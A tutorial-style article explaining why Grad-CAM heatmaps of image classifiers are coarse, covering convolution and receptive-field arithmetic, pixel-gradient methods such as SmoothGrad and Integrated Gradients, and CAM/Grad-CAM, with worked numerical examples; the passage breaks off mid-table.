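# Why Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse, and what finer explanations of image classifiers add

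## How an image classifier turns pixels into a class score

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labeled photographs sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. No person chose the weights for a recorded reason, so the network's answer comes with no explanation. Since 2013 researchers have tried to explain these answers with pictures. Most of these pictures are saliency maps, which score each place in the image by its importance to the output. The best known is the heatmap that a method called Grad-CAM lays over the photograph. How much any such picture can show depends on what information the network has kept at the point where the method reads the network's values.

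### From pixels to a 7 by 7 grid

A color photograph enters the network as a block of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, the block contains 150,528 numbers.

The basic operation on this block is the convolution. A small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, as Dumoulin and Visin explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016). A 3 by 3 kernel with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right is an edge detector. Its products cancel on a blank wall but add up to a large number on an edge that runs from dark on the left to light on the right. Training often produces first-layer kernels that look much like this one, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield,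 2026), a textbook produced largely by prompting an AI model. For a color image the kernel has a slice for each of the three colors, so it has 27 weights instead of nine. The weights stay the same at every position, so a detector trained on cats in the middle of the frame also works on cats in the corner.

A layer holds many kernels, and each one leaves behind its own grid of sums. The pattern detector is a channel, and the grid of its responses across the image is its feature map. Before passing a feature map on, the network usually replaces every negative value with zero, a step that goes by the name of ReLU (rectified linear unit). With $x_{ij}$ for the patch of input around position $(i,j)$ and $w_k$ for the weights of channel $k$, the response is

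$$f_{ijk} = \max(w_k^{\top} x_{ij},\, 0).$$

Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new. With one, each layer can combine patterns found by the layer below into new ones, because its kernels span all of that layer's channels. For example, a layer might combine edges at several angles into a corner, which later layers can combine into more complex patterns.

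Two devices make the grid smaller along the way. Stride is the distance the kernel moves between stops, and a stride of 2 keeps every other position. Pooling slides a window over a feature map and keeps one summary number per stop, typically the largest. For an input $i$ pixels wide, a kernel of width $k$, a stride $s$ and a border of $p$ zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

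$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

For example, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, a 50-layer network whose first layer has a 7 by 7 kernel and a stride of 2. With $i=224$, $k=7$, $s=2$ and $p=3$, the formula gives an output width of 112. The network then halves the width four more times.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grid | Channels | Pixels from one cell to the next |
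|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 224 × 224 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 convolution, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 2 |
| Max pooling, then convolutions | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| Convolutions, the first at stride 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| Convolutions, the first at stride 2 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Convolutions, the first at stride 2 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 |

The network ends up with a 7 by 7 grid of 49 cells, each holding 2,048 numbers. The grid's size depends on the size of the image. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) runs a smaller image through the related ResNet-18 and gets a 3 by 3 grid. The number of channels doubles when the grid's sides halve because, as He and colleagues explain, this keeps the computing cost of each layer about level. The total number of values still falls by half, since there are twice as many channels but only a quarter as many cells. ResNet-50 goes from 802,816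 values at the 56 by 56 stage to 100,352 at the end. This count contradicts Birchfield's explanation that doubling the channels keeps the total amount of information roughly constant. The last layer retains very little detail about position but has many numbers describing each position.

### How much of the image one cell draws on

The cells of the 7 by 7 grid are spaced 32 pixels apart in the image, so each can be matched to a 32-pixel square. But a cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, is far larger than that square, so the cell's value can also depend on pixels outside it.

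The reason is that kernels overlap and their reach compounds. A cell made by a 3 by 3 kernel depends on three cells across in the layer below, and each of those depends on three in the layer below that. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work backward from the last layer with the rule

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l),$$

where $r_l$ is the width of the region in layer $l$ that feeds one final cell. Two 3 by 3 convolutions at stride 1 give 1, then 3, then 5 pixels. Give the lower one a stride of 2 and the answer rises to 7. Each stride multiplies the reach of everything above it, so deep networks with five halvings get very large fields. Araujo and colleagues compute 212 pixels for VGG-16, an older network, and 483 for ResNet-50. The second figure is more than twice the width of the image. On their numbers even the top-left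 cell of ResNet-50 has a field that starts 239 pixels outside the frame and runs to pixel 243, past the far edge, so every one of the 49 cells can in principle respond to every pixel.

The pixels in a cell's receptive field don't influence it equally. A pixel near the middle has more routes through the layers to the cell than one at the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) works this out for a simplified network with one row of pixels, no ReLU, and kernels of width 2 whose weights are all one. After ten such layers, a cell depends on 11 pixels, and the influence of each is a binomial coefficient: 252 for the middle pixel and 1 for each end. As layers are added, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve. Its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows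 in proportion to the number of layers, so the pixels with most of the influence make up a shrinking share of the field.

Trained networks behave roughly this way too. In a network for labeling street scenes, with a full field of 505 pixels, Luo and colleagues measured an effective diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after. That network was not a classifier, and they measured influence by tiny changes to the pixels, so the 150-pixel figure shouldn't be applied directly to ResNet-50. But the result still gives the right picture of a cell, which is centered on its own square, draws heavily on several squares around it, and can be faintly influenced by pixels much farther away.

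### From the grid to the class score

ResNet-50 now has to turn 49 cells into one answer. It does this by global average pooling, which Lin, Chen and Yan introduced in *Network In Network* (2013): replace each feature map by its average. Out come 2,048 numbers, one per channel. A final layer then computes a score for each of 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of them,

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij},$$

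where $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects the channel to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. $S_c$ is the class score, or logit.

Suppose some channel responds to stripes, with a value of 4.9 in one cell and zero in the other 48. Its average is 0.1. If its weight for "tabby cat" is 2, the stripes add 0.2 to the tabby score, and they add exactly 0.2 whichever cell they are in. One could shuffle all 49 cells and the score would not move. Lin and colleagues put it that the averaging "sums out the spatial information", and they counted this as a benefit, since a cat that moves to the left is still a cat. A small experiment of Birchfield's shows the benefit. Birchfield trained two networks to tell a plus sign from a circle, with the shapes near the center in training and near the corners in the test. A plain network with separate weights for every pixel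 got 73.3% right. A convolutional network got 100%; it ended in a pooling step that keeps only each channel's largest response, which discards position just as averaging does. (VGG, by contrast, feeds its last grid into layers with separate weights for each cell, so there position can still count.)

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods mostly explain a class's score rather than its probability, since the probability of "tabby cat" can go up just because the score for "tiger cat" went down.

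Many of those methods rely on the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes with a small change in each pixel. One could find it by changing one value slightly, running the network again, measuring how far the score moves, and repeating this 150,527 times. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, gets all the values in one backward pass from the score to the pixels. It can also stop at a feature map and give the gradient for each cell there. At a ReLU, the backward pass keeps the gradient where the ReLU's input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which the ReLU's inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10 and the gradients arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, so only the 0.4 gets through.

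Near the given image, the class score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) \approx w^{\top}x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient. This holds only for small changes, so the gradient can miss the effect of a large one. For example, a unit that computes $\max(1 - a - b,\, 0)$ outputs 0 when its inputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Small changes to the inputs leave the output at 0, so both gradients are zero, yet setting both inputs to 0 would raise the output to 1. *Saliency Maps* describes this as saturation, where an input can matter a good deal but have zero gradient.

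The vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020), classifies images without convolutions. It cuts the image into square patches that don't overlap and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The next layers use attention, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the others, so even in the first layer a patch can draw on the far side of the image. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $HW/P^2$ tokens. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches therefore gives 196 tokens, in a 14 by 14 grid. Using patches limits the computation in attention, which grows with the square of the number of tokens, as *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) explains. With one token per pixel, there would be about 2.5 billion pairs to compare instead of 38,416. The class scores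 come from one extra token that collects information from the rest, though averaging the patch tokens works about as well. A vision transformer thus has a coarse grid from its first step, whereas ResNet-50 reaches its coarse grid only at the last.

### Where the evidence was, and what it was

A person who asks why a network classified an image as "tabby cat" might want to know which part of the image led to that label, such as the cat or the sofa it lies on. Birchfield describes saliency maps as tools for this spatial question, and a map with one number per cell is a reasonable way to answer it.

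The person might instead be asking which pattern raised the score. Suppose the map is bright over the cat's head. The head has stripes, pointed ears, whiskers and a certain orange color, and any of these could have raised the score. The network represents the differences between them in its channels, which hold 2,048 numbers for that cell, and a map that reduces those to a single number loses this information. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph, known as upsampling, doesn't restore it. A sharper map wouldn't either, because even a perfect outline of the head wouldn't show whether the stripes or the ears mattered. An explanation that shows the pattern itself is called a feature-level explanation.

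The question of where the network responded partly overlaps with the question of what it responded to. A map fine enough to trace individual stripes gives a strong hint about what the network responded to, but not a definite answer, because the same pixels carry color, texture and shape.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on heatmap methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. They warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful map can reveal that the model relies on an unintended shortcut.

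Birchfield deliberately created such a shortcut by putting a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the top-left corner of every automobile picture in a training set of cats and automobiles. The resulting network scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on test images without it, so it clearly depended on the square. A faithful map for this network would show a bright dot in the corner, away from the car. That looks like a malfunction, but an outline of the car would be false. A map made from pixel gradients passed this test, with its brightest point inside the square on 96% of the marked images, compared with none for a network trained without squares. On images without the square, the brightest point of the map for the first network still fell in that corner 56% of the time. It's hard to say whether that is an error, because the absence of a square may well be evidence for "cat" in this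 network.

Unless someone has deliberately planted the feature a network relies on, there is usually no known answer to check a heatmap against. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a network gave the label "greyhound" to a photograph of a dog beside a book. Two gradient methods marked the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. The network may have relied on something other than the dog, even though the dog seems the better answer to anyone who knows what a greyhound is. The chapter summarizes much of the field's practice as "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already".

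Researchers therefore use several scores as stand-ins. For deletion, they remove the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and track the network's confidence in the class. The faster it falls, the better the map. For insertion, they start with a blank or blurred image and restore the top-ranked pixels first, so a faster rise in confidence indicates a better map. In both tests, some of the change may come from the image's unfamiliarity, because a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the training set.

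Infidelity measures how far a map's predictions of changes in the class score are from the actual changes when pixels are altered. If the map's values imply that an alteration should lower the score by 3, but the score drops by 1, the squared error is 4. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors over many random alterations, so lower is better.

Overlap scores compare the map with an outline or box a person has drawn around the object. A common one divides the area shared by the bright region and the outline by the total area they cover. The pointing game is cruder and checks only whether the map's brightest point falls inside the outline or box. These scores measure how well a map locates the object, so they are the right test when that is the goal, but they can be very misleading as tests of faithfulness. A map that highlighted only Birchfield's white square would have no overlap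 with a car elsewhere in the frame, even if the classifier had relied on the square.

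## 2013–2017: Pixel-level gradient maps

Early saliency maps for convolutional networks had a value for every pixel, so the coarse grid of the last layer did not limit their resolution. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* by running backpropagation from a class score to the image. For images close to a given photograph, the class score is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights, so they used the size of each weight to measure how much its pixel mattered.

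Backpropagation gives three derivatives per pixel, for red, green and blue. The map keeps only the one furthest from zero:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{q \in \{R,G,B\}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijq}} \right|.$$

For a 224-pixel square image, this leaves 50,176 values. To test whether the bright pixels fell on the object, Simonyan and colleagues used the maps, with a color-based segmentation step, to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. With five guesses allowed per image, they got 46.4% wrong. The winner got 29.9% wrong but had trained on images with boxes, while Simonyan's network had seen only class labels. So the gradients carried some information about where the object was.

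### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced a similar procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Their deconvolution network runs a trained network in reverse, from a response in a feature map back to the pixels, to show what caused the response. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window, so the method records the position of each maximum, in what they called switches, and puts the value back there on the reverse pass. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is equivalent to computing a gradient, except at the ReLU.

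Where the plain gradient lets a signal through only if the ReLU's forward input was positive, the deconvolution network ignores the forward input and passes back any signal that is itself positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without pooling, so there were no switches to use, and the deconvolution network gave no recognizable picture for its higher layers. They imposed both conditions at once and called the result guided backpropagation. Suppose the same four signals arrive at four ReLUs:

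| | ReLU A | ReLU B | ReLU C | ReLU D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the way forward | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Signal arriving on the way back | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Plain gradient passes on | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution network passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one pixel feeds all four ReLUs with a weight of 1, its plain gradient is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so brightening the pixel slightly would lower the score. The deconvolution network gives the pixel 1.1, and guided backpropagation gives it 0.5. Both get the sign wrong because they discard negative signals. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither method computes a true gradient. They mainly wanted pictures of what single units in the network respond to, and guided backpropagation produced much cleaner ones.

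### The same picture for a cat and a dog

These clean guided backpropagation maps can be nearly identical for different classes, which is a serious defect in explanations of a class score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "tiger cat" map is almost the same as the map for "boxer", a breed of dog.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced this to the extra ReLU condition. They began with a small network that has random weights and so has learned nothing. For each image patch $y$, guided backpropagation adds up the weights $w$ of the kernels that cover the patch and responded to it, multiplied only by positive factors. A kernel responds when $w^{\top}y > 0$, which means its weights point at least partly in the direction of $y$. When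 many such random kernels are added up, the parts perpendicular to $y$ cancel and the sum points in the direction of $y$. The map is therefore a rough copy of the image, whichever class one picks. In the plain gradient, the factors are negative as often as positive, so the sum is only noise.

The copying works because kernels are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 by 3 color kernels are enough for a close copy. When they connected every unit to the whole image, even 70,000 units produced a worse copy than 64 kernels. The deconvolution network lacks the forward condition, but max pooling has much the same effect because the values it selects are mostly positive.

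Training adds a filter to this copy. Early kernels in VGG-16 respond to edges and later layers drop more patches, so smooth background disappears from the map. But the filter is almost the same for every class. Nie and colleagues argue that any two units in the first layer after the convolutions send back nearly the same picture, so mixing them in different proportions changes little. Their direct evidence for this step is thin, a comparison of the weights of two units, but their measurements agree with it. They made maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 photographs, and the plain gradient maps differed between classes far more than those of the other two methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided one hardly changed. Later tests that randomize a trained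 network's weights also count against guided backpropagation.

### Why raw gradients look like noise

The plain gradient does depend on the class, but the map is hard to read because bright pixels scatter across the picture and gather only loosely around the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *SmoothGrad* that the scatter could be real, since isolated pixels might matter to the network. It is real in the narrow sense that the gradient correctly gives the effect of a vanishingly small change, but that effect can be very different after a slightly larger change.

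Hard switching in the ReLUs explains much of this. A ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1 as its input crosses zero. The gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches, and then every path from the pixels to the score through that ReLU enters or leaves the gradient at once. Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with added noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

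Depth makes the instability worse. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using networks that take a single number as input. With one hidden layer, the gradient varied like a random walk as the input changed, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise. Their analysis assumes that, for two typical inputs, half the ReLUs in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. A path through the network that is active for one input then has a one-in-two chance, at each layer, of staying active for the other. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$, which is below 0.001 for ten layers.

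Gradients shatter much less in residual networks such as ResNet-50, because shortcut connections carry values past the layers. With the usual rescaling of values between layers, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ and is still about 0.1 at 100 layers. These results describe untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The results also concern how a gradient changes from one input to another, not how it varies between neighboring pixels of one map. Shattering is therefore probably only part of the reason a trained classifier's map looks speckled.

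If one gradient is unstable, an average of many should be less so. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times, makes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range from the darkest pixel value to the brightest. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They looked through 200 random images and found the maps more coherent than plain gradients, but judged this only by eye. The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example to brighter than white, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the proportion of noise from such samples as high as 12.6%. Some methods from 2022 onward address the source of the problem by softening the ReLU's switch.

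### From sensitivity to contribution

A pixel can have a large gradient and still contribute little to the score. Suppose the score is $3a + 0.5b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$. The score is six times as sensitive to $a$, but $a$ adds only 0.3 to it while $b$ adds 0.45. Gradient times input computes these contributions by multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value. The resulting maps look sharper than raw gradients, though Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. The product is also zero wherever the pixel value is zero, so if zero means black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

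Multiplying does nothing about saturation either. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x,\, 0)$ with an input of 2. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference image $x'$, known as the baseline, and collects gradients along the straight line from there to the real image:

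$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The usual baseline is a black image, so the method fades the photograph in from black, averages each pixel's gradient over the fade, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

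This is an instance of a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x').$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Completeness requires the values to add up to the difference in score, so if they do not, the program needs more steps.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, suppose the function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller value all along the straight path. Another rule, from economics, changes one input at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that Integrated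 Gradients is the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

None of this determines which baseline to choose. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that the guarantees hold only relative to a given baseline and path. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball is missing from this map too. Kavak and Wachinger found the same failure on a photograph of a dark ski mask.

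### What a pixel's value means

A value on a plain gradient map gives the effect of a small change in one pixel on the class score. On an Integrated Gradients map, it gives the pixel's share of the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Neither value shows whether the pixel mattered as part of a stripe, an ear or a color, because backpropagation sums the paths through all the channels. The sign is also hard to interpret. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background can give negative gradients where a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. They found the absolute value clearer for ImageNet photographs.

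A fine map can still hint at a pattern. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The values clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside, and they concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. That is reasonable, but the map doesn't show whether the network responded to a sharp edge, a ring shape or a contrast in color. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs, which is a large gap for questions about texture, because a texture is a relation among many pixels.

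### How the maps compare in 2026 tests

Kavak and Wachinger compared 15 methods on three sets of photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives averages for some of the methods. The last column shows how similar a map stays when it is computed for a different, randomly chosen class, with 1 meaning no change.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Similarity across classes (lower is better) |
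|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution network* | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.785 | 1.000 |
| Guided backpropagation* | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
| Plain gradient, absolute value | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.670 | 0.562 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Integrated Gradients, average over 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

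*ResNet-50 only.

Guided backpropagation finds the object more often than the plain gradient does, even though it gives almost the same map for any class. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline does worse on both deletion and insertion than gradient times input, which takes far less computation. Replacing the black baseline with random noise and averaging over 16 noise images gives the best result in every column, but requires 1,600 gradients per image. Some of that gain may come from the test itself, because Kavak and Wachinger fill deleted pixels with the average color of the training images, and noise centered on mid-gray is closer to that color than black is.

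SmoothGrad was not among their 15 methods, but *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes it in a comparison on ResNet-50. SmoothGrad hit the object in 78% of pointing-game trials, against 74% for the plain gradient and 77% for Integrated Gradients. The margins of error for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. SmoothGrad has a much clearer advantage in stability. Under small changes to the image, its map changed by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.95 for the plain gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score itself back through the layers in shares, reached 83% in the pointing game with its best setting for locating objects.

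Newer methods still use pixel gradients. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) lowers the class score by changing the image in 500 small steps along the gradient, and uses the total change in each pixel as the map. It then blurs the map, with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, to turn scattered pixels into regions. The blur loses much of the fine detail that a full-resolution gradient provides.

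## 2016–2017: Why Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap

Plain gradient maps were noisy, and guided backpropagation maps hardly depended on the class. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor Grad-CAM produce clean heatmaps that do depend on the class by using the network's last grid of feature maps instead of going back to the pixels. That grid has very few cells, and both methods reduce everything the network holds about each cell to a single number.

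### CAM reverses the order of two sums

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks that end the way ResNet-50 does, with global average pooling followed by one weight for each channel and class. Such a network combines the cells first and the channels second. The order makes no difference to the total, so one can also add up the channels within each cell first and the cells afterward:

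$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \cdot \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \frac{1}{49}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

$M^c$ is the class activation map. Its 49 numbers add up to the class score, apart from the constant $b_c$, so each number is exactly what its cell contributed. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the constant and the factor of 1/49, neither of which affects how the map looks.)

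The stripe channel from earlier added 0.2 to the "tabby cat" score, wherever the stripes were. CAM puts that 0.2 (2 × 4.9 / 49) in the cell with the stripes and nothing in the others.

The map depends on the class because the weights are different for each class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was brightest on the rounded top, and the map for "palace" was brightest on the flat part below.

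CAM works only for networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. VGG instead sends its last grid through layers that mix all the cells and channels, so it has no single weight for each channel and class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, then trained the network further. The modified VGG misclassified 33.4% of ImageNet photographs, up from 31.2%. Producing a map therefore required a slightly less accurate classifier, and the map explained that classifier rather than the original.

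### Grad-CAM replaces the class weights with averaged gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the same kind of map without changing the network. Their solution was to estimate each channel's weight from gradients, which backpropagation can supply for any of these networks. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, takes five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network. Record the class score $S_c$ and the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
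2. Backpropagate from the class score to those feature maps. This gives a gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every channel and cell.
3. Average each channel's gradients over the $Z$ cells of the grid, to get one importance weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

4. In each cell, multiply every channel's response by its weight, add up the products, and replace a negative total with zero:

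$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij},\, 0\Big).$$

5. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.

Suppose the grid has only four cells, and one channel's gradients are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its weight is their average, 0.2. Suppose a second channel's weight is −0.1. A cell where the first channel responds with 5 and the second with 4 gets 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. A cell where only the second channel responds has a negative total, so it is set to zero.

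ResNet-50 averages the cells of each channel, so a small change in any cell of a channel has the same effect on the score. All 49 gradients for channel $k$ are therefore $w_k^c/49$, and so is their average. Grad-CAM gives exactly the CAM map with its negative values removed, and Selvaraju and colleagues prove that this holds for every network with the same ending. In VGG the gradients differ from cell to cell, so the average is only an approximation, and the heatmap can mark places that don't affect the score.

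The ReLU in step 4 removes cells that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that such cells often belong to another class in the picture. When they left the ReLU out, their error rate in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Reversing the sign of the gradients can still show which places lower the class's score.

Step 5 discards the scale of the values. In one experiment, the researchers altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner" and about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to "tiger cat". The map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. The researchers present this as robustness to tampering, but it also means that a vivid map doesn't indicate that the network assigned the class a high probability.

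### A smooth picture made from 49 numbers

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 49, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. VGG gives a finer grid of 14 by 14, or 196 cells of 16 by 16 pixels, because Grad-CAM reads its last convolutional layer before the final pooling step. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches also has 196 cells. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to transformers by arranging the last block's tokens back into a grid.

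This first loss comes from the network, which merges the positions before Grad-CAM uses its values. Because receptive fields are wide, part of the evidence behind a hot square may lie next to it.

Upsampling then stretches the 49 values over the whole photograph. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a weighted average of the values of up to four nearby cells, with closer cells counting more. If two neighboring cells have values of 0.2 and 0.8, the pixel halfway between their centers gets 0.5, and a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second gets 0.35. The heatmap shows a gradual change over 32 pixels, and it would look the same if the evidence stopped at a sharp edge. Upsampling computes all 50,176 pixel values from the original 49, so it makes the map smoother without adding information about the network.

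The alternative gives every pixel the value of its nearest cell, which leaves visible blocks. In *Winsor-CAM*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods and consider the blocky version arguably truer to the network, though harder to read. They warn that the choice can bias how precise people think a map is. Most Grad-CAM software uses the smooth version by default.

The grid also limits where the brightest point can be. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that bilinear interpolation can't create a peak between cell centers, so the brightest point is always at the center of a cell. In ResNet-50 there are 49 such positions. An object that covers 2% of the photograph has about the same area as one cell. If it is narrower than a cell, it can lie between two centers, and then no choice of channel weights can put the brightest point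 on it.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object needs to cover about four cells, or 64 by 64 pixels on a 7 by 7 grid. Their geometric argument requires objects two cells wide, which seems stricter than necessary, since any stretch one cell wide already contains a cell's center. But their measurements were close to the estimate. Adding a map from a finer layer improved results for small objects, and the benefit disappeared once objects covered somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

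An earlier experiment also suggests that grid size matters. Zhou and colleagues modified GoogLeNet, another classifier, so that its last grid had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. They drew boxes around the hot regions and counted an answer as correct only if both the class and the box were right. The error rate fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, even though the modified network misclassified more photographs (35.0% against 31.9%). These figures imply that, among correctly classified photographs, the box was wrong about 33% of the time instead of 41%. The modification also removed several layers and added a new one, so the grid may not account for the whole improvement.

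Even a 14 by 14 grid can be too coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for training a network to outline objects, and found that the maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. They suggest that the maps' low resolution was the likely cause.

### Different patterns can give the same heat

The second loss happens inside Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50, the weighted sum turns each cell's 2,048 numbers into one, so 100,352 numbers become 49.

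Suppose that two channels support the class "zebra", one that responds to stripes and one that responds to the shape of a horse. A third channel responds to spots and counts against the class. Four cells might look like this:

| | Stripes (weight 2) | Horse shape (weight 2) | Spots (weight −1) | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Cell B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Cell C | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
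| Cell D | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

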